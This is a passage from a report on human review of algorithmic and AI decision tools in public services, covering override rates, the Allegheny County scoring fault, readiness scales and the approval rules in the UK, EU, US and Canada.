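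Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, found that the full version had rated 72% of violent reoffenders as medium or low risk. The audit puts the reoffending rate at very roughly 5%, which would make the missed reoffenders 3.6% of assessments. The validators could therefore have agreed with the algorithm 95% of the time whether they corrected all of those ratings or none.

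High agreement may also mean the tool is reasonably good. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied it, considers it about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. However, two equally accurate assessors can make different mistakes, and a second opinion is most useful when they do.

The rate also excludes prisoners nobody has assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and 79% of them had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either not done one or let it expire.

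### What an override rate of 3% can mean

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and reviewers override 300 of them. The table shows three situations that would produce this 3% override rate, assuming reviewers always decide correctly once they reject an output.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errs 3% of the time, perfect reviewers | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
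| System errs 20% of the time, reviewers catch 15% of errors | 2,000 | 300 | 0 | 1,700 |
| System errs 20% of the time, reviewers reject at random | 2,000 | 60 | 240 | 1,940 |

In the notation of the earlier formula for errors that survive review, the override rate is *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *H* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject and *F* is the share of right outputs that they reject. Knowing the override rate alone is therefore not enough to work out *e*, *H* and *F*.

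Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 10% to 3%, the system may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped checking its outputs. The UK framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, notes that a high override rate may point to poor performance or a lack of trust. It does not give a similar warning about a low rate, which may be more dangerous because it looks like success.

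### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided much better evidence. Call screeners there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculated from county records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or above, the report was labeled "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

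The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some facts that were in its records. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) calculated the scores the model should have shown and compared them with the scores screeners saw and what the screeners did.

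Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. They sent 66% of all reports with a mandatory label for investigation, but 57% of those whose label was wrong. When a report should have had the label, they were about equally likely to send it for investigation however low the displayed score was.

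The tool changed which families the screeners chose to investigate. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The investigation results support the screeners' judgement. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. This outcome is available only for reports that screeners sent on, so it does not show how many at-risk children the screeners missed.

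An override rate would have combined all these decisions into one number. The fault let the researchers compare decisions about reports that displayed similar scores, some correct and some wrong. Showing screeners wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. Laboratory studies can also compare correct and wrong outputs, but their participants know that a mistake will not harm a child. These screeners were handling reports about real families and did not know there was an error to find.

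The study has limits. The fault affected families whose records contained the missing facts, so it was not random. The "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from the right data. The screeners coped well with faulty data, but they might not notice when the model misjudges a family from accurate data.

Screeners were also better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as those with correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges given mistaken sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A record of overrides should therefore include their direction.

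### What may have helped the screeners

The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's data system, where the family's history was correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also had time to check the records and the authority to disagree with the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the lack of an explanation for each score may have helped too. If the tool had listed the facts behind each score, screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The researchers studied past decisions, so they could not test which of these conditions mattered.

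In both Allegheny and Poland, disagreeing with the computer took extra effort and drew a supervisor's attention. The Allegheny screeners still declined to investigate about a third of the reports with mandatory labels, while the Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Extra effort alone does not seem to stop people from overriding a system. The Polish counsellors had only a few minutes per person, which probably made a large difference.

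### What to record with the rate

To interpret an override rate, an organisation needs specialists to check a sample of outputs without knowing what the reviewer decided. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because the missed errors are among them. It need not be large. In the example with 1,700 errors left, a sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about 17 or 18 wrong ones, compared with none in the example with the perfect reviewers.

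Planted errors show what share of wrong outputs reviewers catch. The override rate becomes useful when combined with this share and the system's error rate. Suppose an independent sample shows that a system errs 5% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of planted errors. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong, and reviewers catch 200 of them and miss 300. If they override 300 outputs in total, the other 100 overrides must have rejected correct outputs.

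The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers catch 40% of obvious planted errors but only 10% of real ones, 450 errors get through.

The time spent on each case can show which reviews were too short to be thorough. A caseworker who accepts a summary of a 50-page transcript after two minutes has not read the transcript. A long review time is weaker evidence of thoroughness, since the caseworker may have left the file open during a phone call. A log of which source pages the caseworker opened would help to interpret the time.

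The records should also show whom the overrides affect, because an overall override rate would not reveal differences between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### From risk scores to written summaries

The percentages from Poland, Spain and Allegheny County should not be applied to language models. A reviewer can only keep or change a risk score, but can correct one sentence of a model's summary, use half of it or ignore it without saying so. Corrections of fact need their own category, because a service that counts every edit will record changes of style as overrides, while one that counts only rejected summaries will miss cases where a caseworker adds an arrest the summary left out.

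Errors are easier to confirm in a summary than in a risk score. A specialist can compare a summary with its transcript on the same day. A prediction about violence may take months to test, and even then the outcome is hard to interpret, because police protection may have prevented an attack. Independent samples should therefore work better for summaries than for risk scores.

Short interviews and fear of supervisors would probably discourage staff from challenging a summary as well as a score. The summariser may also weaken one protection that the Allegheny screeners had. They received the score in addition to the call and the records, while a summary may replace some of the reading.

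The reporting inbox for the British asylum summariser received only seven reports in four months, although about 15% of the summaries that specialists sampled failed two reviews. This gap shows that the inbox is a poor measure of how often the tool fails. It does not prove that faulty summaries misled caseworkers, who may have noticed other faults and worked around them without telling anyone.

### How reviewers' readiness can fade

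Reviewers who perform well at launch may do worse when their workload grows. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic ratings when the pandemic increased their work. The report does not give the size of the change. A service can track the effect of workload by comparing how often its reviewers catch planted errors in busy and quiet weeks.

People may also lose the skills they need to check a system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared bowel examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

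The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Searching a live image also differs from checking a written summary. Still, the doctors were experienced, and a decline within three months would be fast enough to matter for any service that treats its staff as a backup.

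New staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who joined after the tool's launch would do as well as those who had learned to work without it. The same question applies to the asylum service, where staff turnover is high and many caseworkers may soon have no experience of preparing a decision without a summary.

A test at launch cannot settle this, so the service has to repeat the test and report new recruits' results separately. It could also give every caseworker a few cases each month without the tool, which would keep them in practice and let specialists check whether their unaided work was getting worse.

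## Readiness scales and approval rules

An approver may have good evidence about an AI system and still be unsure whether it should go live. For example, a usability test may have gone well and a pilot may have saved time, but staff in an experiment may have missed half the planted errors. Readiness scales help approvers judge how far testing has progressed. Approval rules determine who decides, what evidence they need and whether anyone else has to agree.

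### Human Readiness Levels

Engineers have long used Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale from NASA, to describe how mature a technology is. Level 1 means someone has observed a basic principle, and level 9 means the finished system has worked in real operations. The scale does not measure whether people can use the system.

*Applying the HRL Scale to Human-Machine Teaming* (See, 2020) illustrates the gap with the Stinger, a missile that the US Army introduced at technology level 9. When soldiers operated it, its probability of destroying a target was 30% lower than the design figure. Firing it took 18 steps, and the designers had assumed that soldiers would perform perfectly.

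The Human Readiness Level scale adds nine matching levels that rate readiness for human use. A committee led by See, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote the scale's standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. The American National Standards Institute approved it in September 2021, according to HFES's *technical standards*. The table gives both scales in shortened form.

| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
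|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Relevant human abilities and behaviour observed |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Concepts and design guidelines for users defined |
| 3 | Key functions shown by analysis or experiment | Requirements for supporting users established |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | Modelling and tests of parts of the task completed |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Users have tried prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the task |
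| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Design mature and demonstrated in a close simulation or the real setting |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the operational setting | Design tested there with working equipment and representative users |
| 8 | Finished system qualified through tests | Finished system tested and approved in real operations with representative users |
| 9 | System proven in operations | System in successful use, with systematic monitoring of how people perform |

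To leave a level, a project has to meet exit criteria and show supporting evidence. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a 2020 version of the scale with 74 yes/no questions. At level 1, for example, assessors ask whether the team has identified the key characteristics of potential users. By level 8, according to See, they ask whether it has satisfactorily resolved the problems people have using the system. Qualified human factors specialists decide whether the evidence supports a "yes".

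Human readiness and technology readiness should rise together. HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a draft of the standard, grades the risk when human readiness falls behind. Up to technology level 5, a gap of one level is a moderate risk, two is high and three or more is very high. From level 6, a gap of one level is high and two is very high, because engineers are about to freeze the design. After that, the project can often do little except train users to cope, and the FDA ranks training among the weakest remedies for a confusing device.

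The standard treats human readiness as a property of the technology. It assesses whether the intended users can operate the system in their actual working conditions, not whether particular staff are fit or rested enough to work that day. A level therefore describes the tests a system has passed with representative users, and an organisation that later replaces most of its staff cannot assume the result still applies.

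### An emergency dispatch system, level by level

The draft standard works through the example of software that replaces manual dispatch of emergency vehicles. Staff take a call, the software helps them choose a vehicle, and the crew receives a route.

At level 1, specialists look for general human limits that could cause trouble. Dispatchers, for example, must do several things at once with limited memory, and some are colour-blind. At level 2, they study similar systems for common errors and choose measures such as response time and accuracy. At level 3, they work out what each person needs to know, including during busy periods in a noisy room, and write requirements for the screens.

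At level 4, experts comment on static versions of the screens. At level 5, people handle parts of realistic emergencies with a prototype, at low and high call volumes, and the team looks for tasks that make them slow, overloaded or inaccurate. At level 6, call-centre and vehicle staff use working software in every kind of scenario, and the team sets acceptable performance for each display and task.

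At level 7, staff use the final development version in a real operational setting. The test includes areas without a signal, satellite navigation failures and vehicles that are not where the screen shows them. At level 8, the team repeats the tests with the finished product and fixes any remaining problems. Level 9 begins when the service uses the system, and specialists keep monitoring errors and accidents.

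The wrong vehicle locations are especially relevant to AI because they test whether dispatchers cope when the software gives them incorrect information. The equivalent for the asylum summariser would be a summary that omits an arrest.

That makes the summariser hard to rate. It is in live use, so its technology level is 9. Its pilot involved real caseworkers and real claims, which might suggest human readiness level 7. But from level 6 onwards, tests must include abnormal situations, and in the pilot specialists removed the summaries they judged faulty before caseworkers saw them. Unless the ministry's unpublished user acceptance test included such situations, a strict assessor would give the summariser a human readiness level of 5. A lenient one might award level 9, because caseworkers use the tool and specialists sample its output.

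An organisation therefore needs to know whether different assessors would give the same rating. Salazar and colleagues describe a small test of this but give no result. They also asked specialists to find the first question on the scale that would have exposed a problem in a past project. The specialists already knew the problem, so the exercise does not show that a team would have found it at the time.

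### Using the scale for AI

The US Department of Defense adopted the scale in August 2025, according to its *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* reports that an engineer has applied the scale to four Army software programs and that the Federal Aviation Administration is working out how to use it. The standard is due for its five-year review.

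*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the scale to machine learning. At every level, a project must meet one technical and one social exit criterion. The paper's example is a model that reads records of equipment failures and helps staff decide which repairs to do first.

| Level | Technical criterion | Social criterion |
|---|---|---|
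| 2 | The team has collected, labelled and cleaned the maintenance records. | Designers have guidelines for presenting the model's output to staff. |
| 5 | In a simulation, the model's rankings agree with experts' judgements. | Maintenance staff use the rankings to prioritise simulated jobs. |
| 7 | The model performs well on live work orders, including on false alarms and missed faults. | Staff use the complete system for routine work and emergencies. |

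Paired criteria prevent a team from moving up just because its model has become more accurate. But Yalim and Handley give no results from a team that has followed their guidance. They acknowledge that social criteria such as well-calibrated trust lack standard measures, and that nobody has yet shown how much the scale reduces errors. Some of the criteria also need revision. For example, a team must complete "ongoing monitoring" to leave level 8, but ongoing monitoring has no end point.

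Ratings go out of date because AI systems keep changing. Yalim and Handley recommend a new assessment after every significant update but concede that "significant" is hard to define. They also suggest that the scale may need fundamental changes for generative AI, because its output is unpredictable.

The standard also leaves the testing methods to the organisation. Handley notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that many organisations have no formal process for producing the necessary data. A defence contractor may have a human factors department, but a council that buys a note-taking tool probably doesn't. The council could still use the scale as a checklist, but a rating would mean little without someone qualified to run and interpret the tests.

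### Judging the organisation

An organisation may be unable to support a system even after representative users have tested it successfully. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes Institutional Alignment Readiness, a framework with five dimensions for judging whether an organisation is ready to use a specific system at a specific scale.

| Dimension | What the assessors look for |
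|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Clear approval authority, trained operators, and a fit with daily work and the service calendar |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Representative data that the organisation can collect and share |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers with authority to override the system and somewhere to refer people |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot |
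| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent procedures and a way to challenge results |

The framework comes from two anonymised projects in a large national school system. In one, software estimated young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who might need a referral. The team had an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools then took more than six additional months because each site required approval and coordination.

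The project has since reached about a dozen schools and is somewhere between internal validation and a limited pilot. It still needed data from more kinds of schools, qualified people available to see the children the system flagged, and rules for sharing sensitive data between the organisation's units. The school calendar also limited when the team could collect data or begin a rollout.

In the other project, software analysed children's speech and reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The project replaced an earlier one that failed because the necessary data did not exist. The speech tool reached a limited pilot, but internal reviewers set conditions for going further. The organisation had to restrict who could see a child's risk score, compare the tool with existing screening, prevent stigmatising labels and create a formal referral route. It also needed rules on consent and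 data retention, and a plan for continuing the work if its leaders changed.

These conditions are sensible because a correct warning about a child's reading does no good if no specialist is available to help, and could do harm if a teacher treats it as a diagnosis. Legara and colleagues argue that ordinary model evaluations would not have revealed these obstacles.

The cases are weaker evidence for the framework itself. The researchers derived the five dimensions from these cases, so the cases cannot also show that the dimensions predict success elsewhere, and the researchers do not claim that they do. One of the main obstacles, training data from too narrow a range of schools, is partly a technical weakness. The framework checks whether human reviewers exist and have authority, but not whether they catch errors.

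The two approaches would expose different problems with the asylum summariser. A Human Readiness Level assessment should show that the pilot did not test caseworkers on summaries known to be faulty. An institutional assessment should identify the high staff turnover and the pressure to decide more claims. Neither would measure how often caseworkers catch errors unless the organisation ran a test with planted errors.

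### What a single number hides

Legara and colleagues deliberately give no overall score. Some shortcomings, such as having no legal basis for sharing data, should stop a launch. Others may only limit its scale, such as having only enough trained operators for a pilot. Others are acceptable if someone monitors them. The team can conclude that the organisation is not ready, or that it is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or a broader launch.

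An average would hide these differences. Suppose an assessor gave each dimension a mark out of 5. An organisation that scored 4 in every dimension would average 4, and so would one with four 5s and a 0. If the 0 were for the legal basis, the second organisation should not launch.

Like an average, a Human Readiness Level doesn't show the reason for a result. One tool may remain at level 5 because its team has not yet tested it with new recruits, and another because half its users misread the output. The first tool may need another week of testing, and the second may need a new design.

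The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) has teams score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A very unlikely catastrophe scores 5 (1 × 5), the same as a negligible issue that is almost certain (5 × 1). Teams may weight the scores, and well-chosen weights can reduce this problem.

The likelihood score also depends on how a team describes the event. The toolkit classes a probability below 5% as "rare" without specifying whether this applies to one case or a year of service. Suppose 1% of summaries led to a wrongful refusal of asylum, which a team rated as having the highest impact. The risk for a single claim is rare, so it scores 5 overall. But if the service handles thousands of claims a year, at least one such refusal is almost certain, and the same problem scores 25.

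A single readiness score can still be useful. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who helped develop the human readiness scale, told Sandia National Laboratories that generals and other decision-makers already understood technology readiness levels. If a system scores 9 for technology and 5 for human readiness, a busy official can see that testing with users has fallen behind. Before approving the system, the official should ask which exit criteria it failed and why.

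### Who has to approve an AI system

A requirement to delay a launch can come from law, government policy or an organisation's own rules, but neither readiness framework imposes one. The UK has guidance in its AI Playbook and the risk toolkit, as well as the Reference Operating Model in CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026). The EU has its AI Act, the US government has memorandum M-25-21, and Canada has its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The table compares them as of December 2026.

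| Rules | Who signs | Evidence about users | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Playbook and *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | The department, under its own procedures | User research and meaningful human control, with no common pass mark | No general requirement |
| CDDO's Reference Operating Model | The senior responsible owner or a departmental board | Tests of handover and override, with no pass mark | External audit for critical-risk systems |
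| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider declares that the system conforms, and the deployer decides to use it | A design that allows oversight, and competent, trained overseers | An outside assessor for some systems |
| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | An agency official accepts the risk | Training and assessment of operators, and feedback from users | A reviewer in the agency who did not develop the system |
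| Canada's Directive | The deputy head at impact level III, the Treasury Board at level IV | Staff training | Expert peer review from level II |

### The United Kingdom

British government departments mostly approve their own AI systems. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is guidance, not law. According to Yorke, it tells departments to choose objective measures for a system's outputs, validate high-risk decisions and make sure people can intervene meaningfully. It does not prescribe a common measure or threshold. The voluntary AI Testing Framework adds a go/no-go decision by senior owners or governance boards.

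The risk toolkit recommends that a department's board approve how much risk the department is willing to accept. Ideally, an AI governance officer should lead a team that includes technical staff, lawyers, security specialists and end users. The team can use past user errors and research with early versions to estimate how likely a problem is. Evidence about users can therefore inform the decision, but a department can follow the scoring method without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

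The Reference Operating Model sets fixed thresholds for every level of risk. It describes its guidance as centrally endorsed and lists seven mandatory commitments for any live public-sector AI service, including a named owner and tested ways to override the system or shut it down.

But its official status is doubtful. It is a self-described "reference release" on a website of CDDO, a digital office that the government merged into the Government Digital Service in 2025, and it cites no law or instruction that obliges departments to follow it. Yorke's list of current UK guidance, fixed at the end of October 2026, does not include it, though the list is only a sample, so its absence proves little. Without clearer evidence, departments should treat the model as a detailed reference, not a binding rule.

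The model is also unclear about who approves a launch. Its governance description gives the decision to a departmental assurance board, but its table of responsibilities makes the senior responsible owner accountable and lists the board only as a body to consult. For high and critical risks, the board must sign off and the strategic AI Governance Board must be told. A department that adopted the model would have to decide what happens if the owner and the board disagree.

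### When 90% passes and when it fails

The Operating Model sorts systems into four tiers and sets a minimum accuracy for each, measured on test cases with known answers. A service that scores below its minimum must pause.

| Risk tier | Examples | Minimum accuracy | Maximum share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal look-ups | 70% | 10% |
| Medium | Drafting assistants, meeting summaries that affect decisions, non-binding guidance | 85% | 5% |
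| High | Benefits triage, advice with real consequences for citizens | 92% | 2% |
| Critical | Decisions with legal consequences, services for vulnerable people | 95% | 1% |

A tool that is 90% accurate passes if its owner classifies it as medium risk and fails if the owner classifies it as high risk. GOV.UK Chat, which has a reported accuracy of 90%, could be classified either way. Its answers are non-binding guidance, which suggests medium risk, but a wrong answer about tax or benefits can cost someone money, so it could also count as high risk.

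The asylum summariser is even harder to classify because it resembles a meeting summary that affects decisions (medium risk) but serves a legal process for vulnerable people (critical risk). In the pilot, specialists accepted 91% of summaries, enough for the medium tier but not for the two above it. Of the 203 summaries sampled after launch, about 78% did not fail the first assessment. Counting only those that failed twice as failures raises the figure to just over 85%, barely enough for the medium tier. The Home Office's marking form does not measure accuracy quite as intended in the model, but a department could face the same choices with any marking scheme.

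A tool can also score above its true accuracy by chance. One that is right 90% of the time has about a one in three chance of scoring at least 92% on a test of 100 cases, but only about a 2% chance on a test of 1,000. The model requires a confidence interval only in the critical tier, so a high-risk tool could pass by luck on a small sample.

None of the model's numerical thresholds measures how well users perform, so a team can meet them all even if its reviewers accept everything they see. The four main thresholds cover correct outputs, differences in accuracy between groups, unsupported claims, and refusals of unsafe or irrelevant requests. Others cover matters such as cost overruns and late responses to complaints. CDDO does tell teams to test how work passes between the AI and staff, whether staff can override the system, and whether people with low digital confidence can use it.

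This could lead an approver to prefer the wrong system. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the errors made by a 90% accurate tool, but only 10% of the errors made by a 93% accurate tool. In both services, reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs and make errors in 10% of the cases they take over. The formula for errors that survive review then gives each service an error rate of just under 7%. If both tools were classed as high-risk, the 93% tool would pass and the 90% tool would fail, although the public would receive equally accurate decisions.

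A department could close this gap by setting a threshold for reviewers, such as catching at least 60% of serious planted errors. The 90% tool would then leave about 5% of cases in error, fewer than the 93% tool does with its less effective reviewers.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help authorities assess asylum applications or decide who is eligible for benefits.

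Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend use in specified circumstances if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

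Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who could be harmed, how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority but generally does not need its permission to proceed.

Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, including benefits and asylum, the provider does this check itself. Some biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Yorke stresses that checking a system is different from authorising a public body to use it. The Act requires independent approval for that use only in particular cases, such as certain police uses of biometric identification. A public body can also be the provider, and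 so may assess its own system, if it builds a tool on a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation adopted that year, postponed them. The requirements for the listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An EU agency that launches a benefits tool today does not yet have to meet Articles 14, 26 and 27, though it may have duties under data protection and equality law.

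Even then, some tools may avoid the high-risk category. The Act has an exception for systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment and pose no significant risk, as long as they do not profile people. A provider might argue that an asylum summariser qualifies because an official still makes the decision. That argument depends on evidence that officials notice omissions, since a summary that leaves out an arrest can change the decision.

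Article 14 has a similar weakness because it sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Awareness of a risk may not be enough, since a warning about bias made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment. Providers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They could include a test with planted errors, but the Act does not specifically require one.

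### The United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies on 3 April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the agency cannot inspect the model or its data, it can query the service and examine the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs, and includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. An official must then accept the risk.

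Of these rules, the memorandum comes closest to requiring evidence about users. Agencies must train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI and seek feedback from end users and the public. They must also monitor the system, maintain human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. But the memorandum sets no pass mark for operators, so one agency could use a quiz after a training course while another tests whether operators catch errors planted in realistic cases.

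Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their existing high-impact systems met these minimum practices. They must stop using any system that does not comply, unless it has a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must track its waivers and report them to OMB. Limited pilots can also be exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency should still follow the practices where it can.

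The pilot exemption makes sense if an agency uses the pilot to gather the missing evidence, but it is risky if the pilot affects real people and nobody measures whether operators notice errors.

As in Europe, much depends on how a tool is classified. An agency could argue that its official's judgement, not the AI's summary, is the principal basis for a decision, but that is wrong if the official reads little besides the summary. Testing how officials use a tool therefore helps determine whether the rules apply to it, as well as whether it passes.

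### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make decisions themselves, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official make the final decision. Before launch, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very serious and potentially irreversible effects).

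At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. Canada's requirement for outside scrutiny is the clearest among these rules. From level II, the department must get a peer review from an expert, such as an academic or a specialist from a government body, and publish the review or a summary before launch. At level IV, it needs at least two forms of review.

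The rules are weaker on evidence about users. Departments must train their staff, and at level IV they must be able to verify that staff have completed the training. The 2025 trial with AI-trained doctors showed that people who complete a course may still fail to recognise a wrong output.

The questionnaire also combines many answers into one score, and small changes in that score can change a system's level. Level II ends at 50% of the maximum impact score, and level III starts just above that. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risks, the assessment deducts 15% from its impact score. This deduction moves a system that scored 55% from level III to level II, where it no longer needs the department head's approval or a person to make the final decision.

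Precautions may lower the risk, so there is a reasonable argument for rewarding them. But if the department earned points by promising human review, the score could fall before anyone tested whether the review worked. A peer reviewer should therefore ask which precautions the department has tested.

### What 37 documents leave open

Yorke examined 19 UK and 18 EU documents that set requirements for AI in public services, including laws, guidance and official strategies. Both sets call for organisations to test AI systems, monitor them and have people review the outputs. But they largely leave organisations to decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

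The UK and EU differ mainly in who makes these choices. The UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI, while the EU places more testing duties on providers, who must choose suitable measures and thresholds in advance. The UK documents contain few thresholds. The AI Testing Framework gives one, only as an illustration, under which reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable.

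The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, and a guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, but neither specifies how much variation is too much. In Yorke's experiment with GPT-4o, 5.4% of questions did not get the same answer in all five runs, even though the settings were identical. That much variation might be acceptable for exploring a set of documents but not for deciding who receives a benefit.

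The analysis covers requirements, not what organisations do in practice, and leaves out guidance from individual EU countries. AI tools helped sort the passages. Yorke checked every entry but does not report testing whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. Still, the absence of common thresholds is fairly easy to verify, so the broad finding does not depend on fine distinctions between categories.

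There is a good case for leaving organisations some discretion, because they know their tasks, users and likely errors better than a central office does. An 85% threshold has different implications for a chatbot that gives incomplete answers than for a tool that leaves arrests out of asylum summaries. A fixed threshold can also lead teams to improve the score instead of the service. Yorke draws on research into management-based regulation, in which the law requires organisations to control risks but lets them design the controls.

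By contrast, CDDO argues that without clear thresholds, departments often don't know what is good enough and so don't deploy AI at all. It says common minimums would let teams proceed with more confidence and make their results easier to compare. This is plausible, but a minimum for model accuracy alone could give teams too much confidence, because it leaves out the people who have to catch the remaining errors.

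Discretion also lets an organisation choose a test that gives it a higher score. Yorke's default configuration agreed with human coders on 69.6% of questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations gave the same answer, agreement rose to 79.0%, although no answers had changed. Under the Operating Model, that choice would turn a narrow failure in the low-risk tier into a comfortable pass. Leaving out the disputed questions might be justified if people handled all such cases in the live service, but an approver would need to know they had been left out.

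Yorke proposes keeping the discretion but making organisations justify how they use it. A short record would state what the system is for, which version the team tested, which cases the team left out, how much the answers varied and which outputs go to a reviewer. It would also name the person responsible for the assessment and list anything the team had not tested. Yorke has not tried out such a record, and it would not by itself show whether reviewers do their job well.

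## Approvals given, refused and skipped

The rules for approving AI systems are public, but few organisations publish their approval records. Most of what is known about approvals in practice comes from journalists, auditors and public inventories, and in one case from a company explaining its own mistake. The cases range from a Dutch city that stopped a project after years of precautions to a US immigration agency whose officers used a face-recognition app while the agency was still working on the tests required before launch.

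### Amsterdam refuses a welfare-fraud model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments can stall in the meantime, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to refer. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the serious errors.

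Most of the detail comes from *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on its results.

The team chose a type of model that shows how each factor affects a score, and it left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It defined fairness as wrongful investigations falling equally on different groups. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

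The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard the plan in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to treating year of birth as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control. In response, the team removed age and some other factors from the model, leaving 15, but the council had no power to stop the project and the team carried on.

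In May 2022 the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team also checked its own caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before launching a model, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It then adjusted the weight of past cases in training until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

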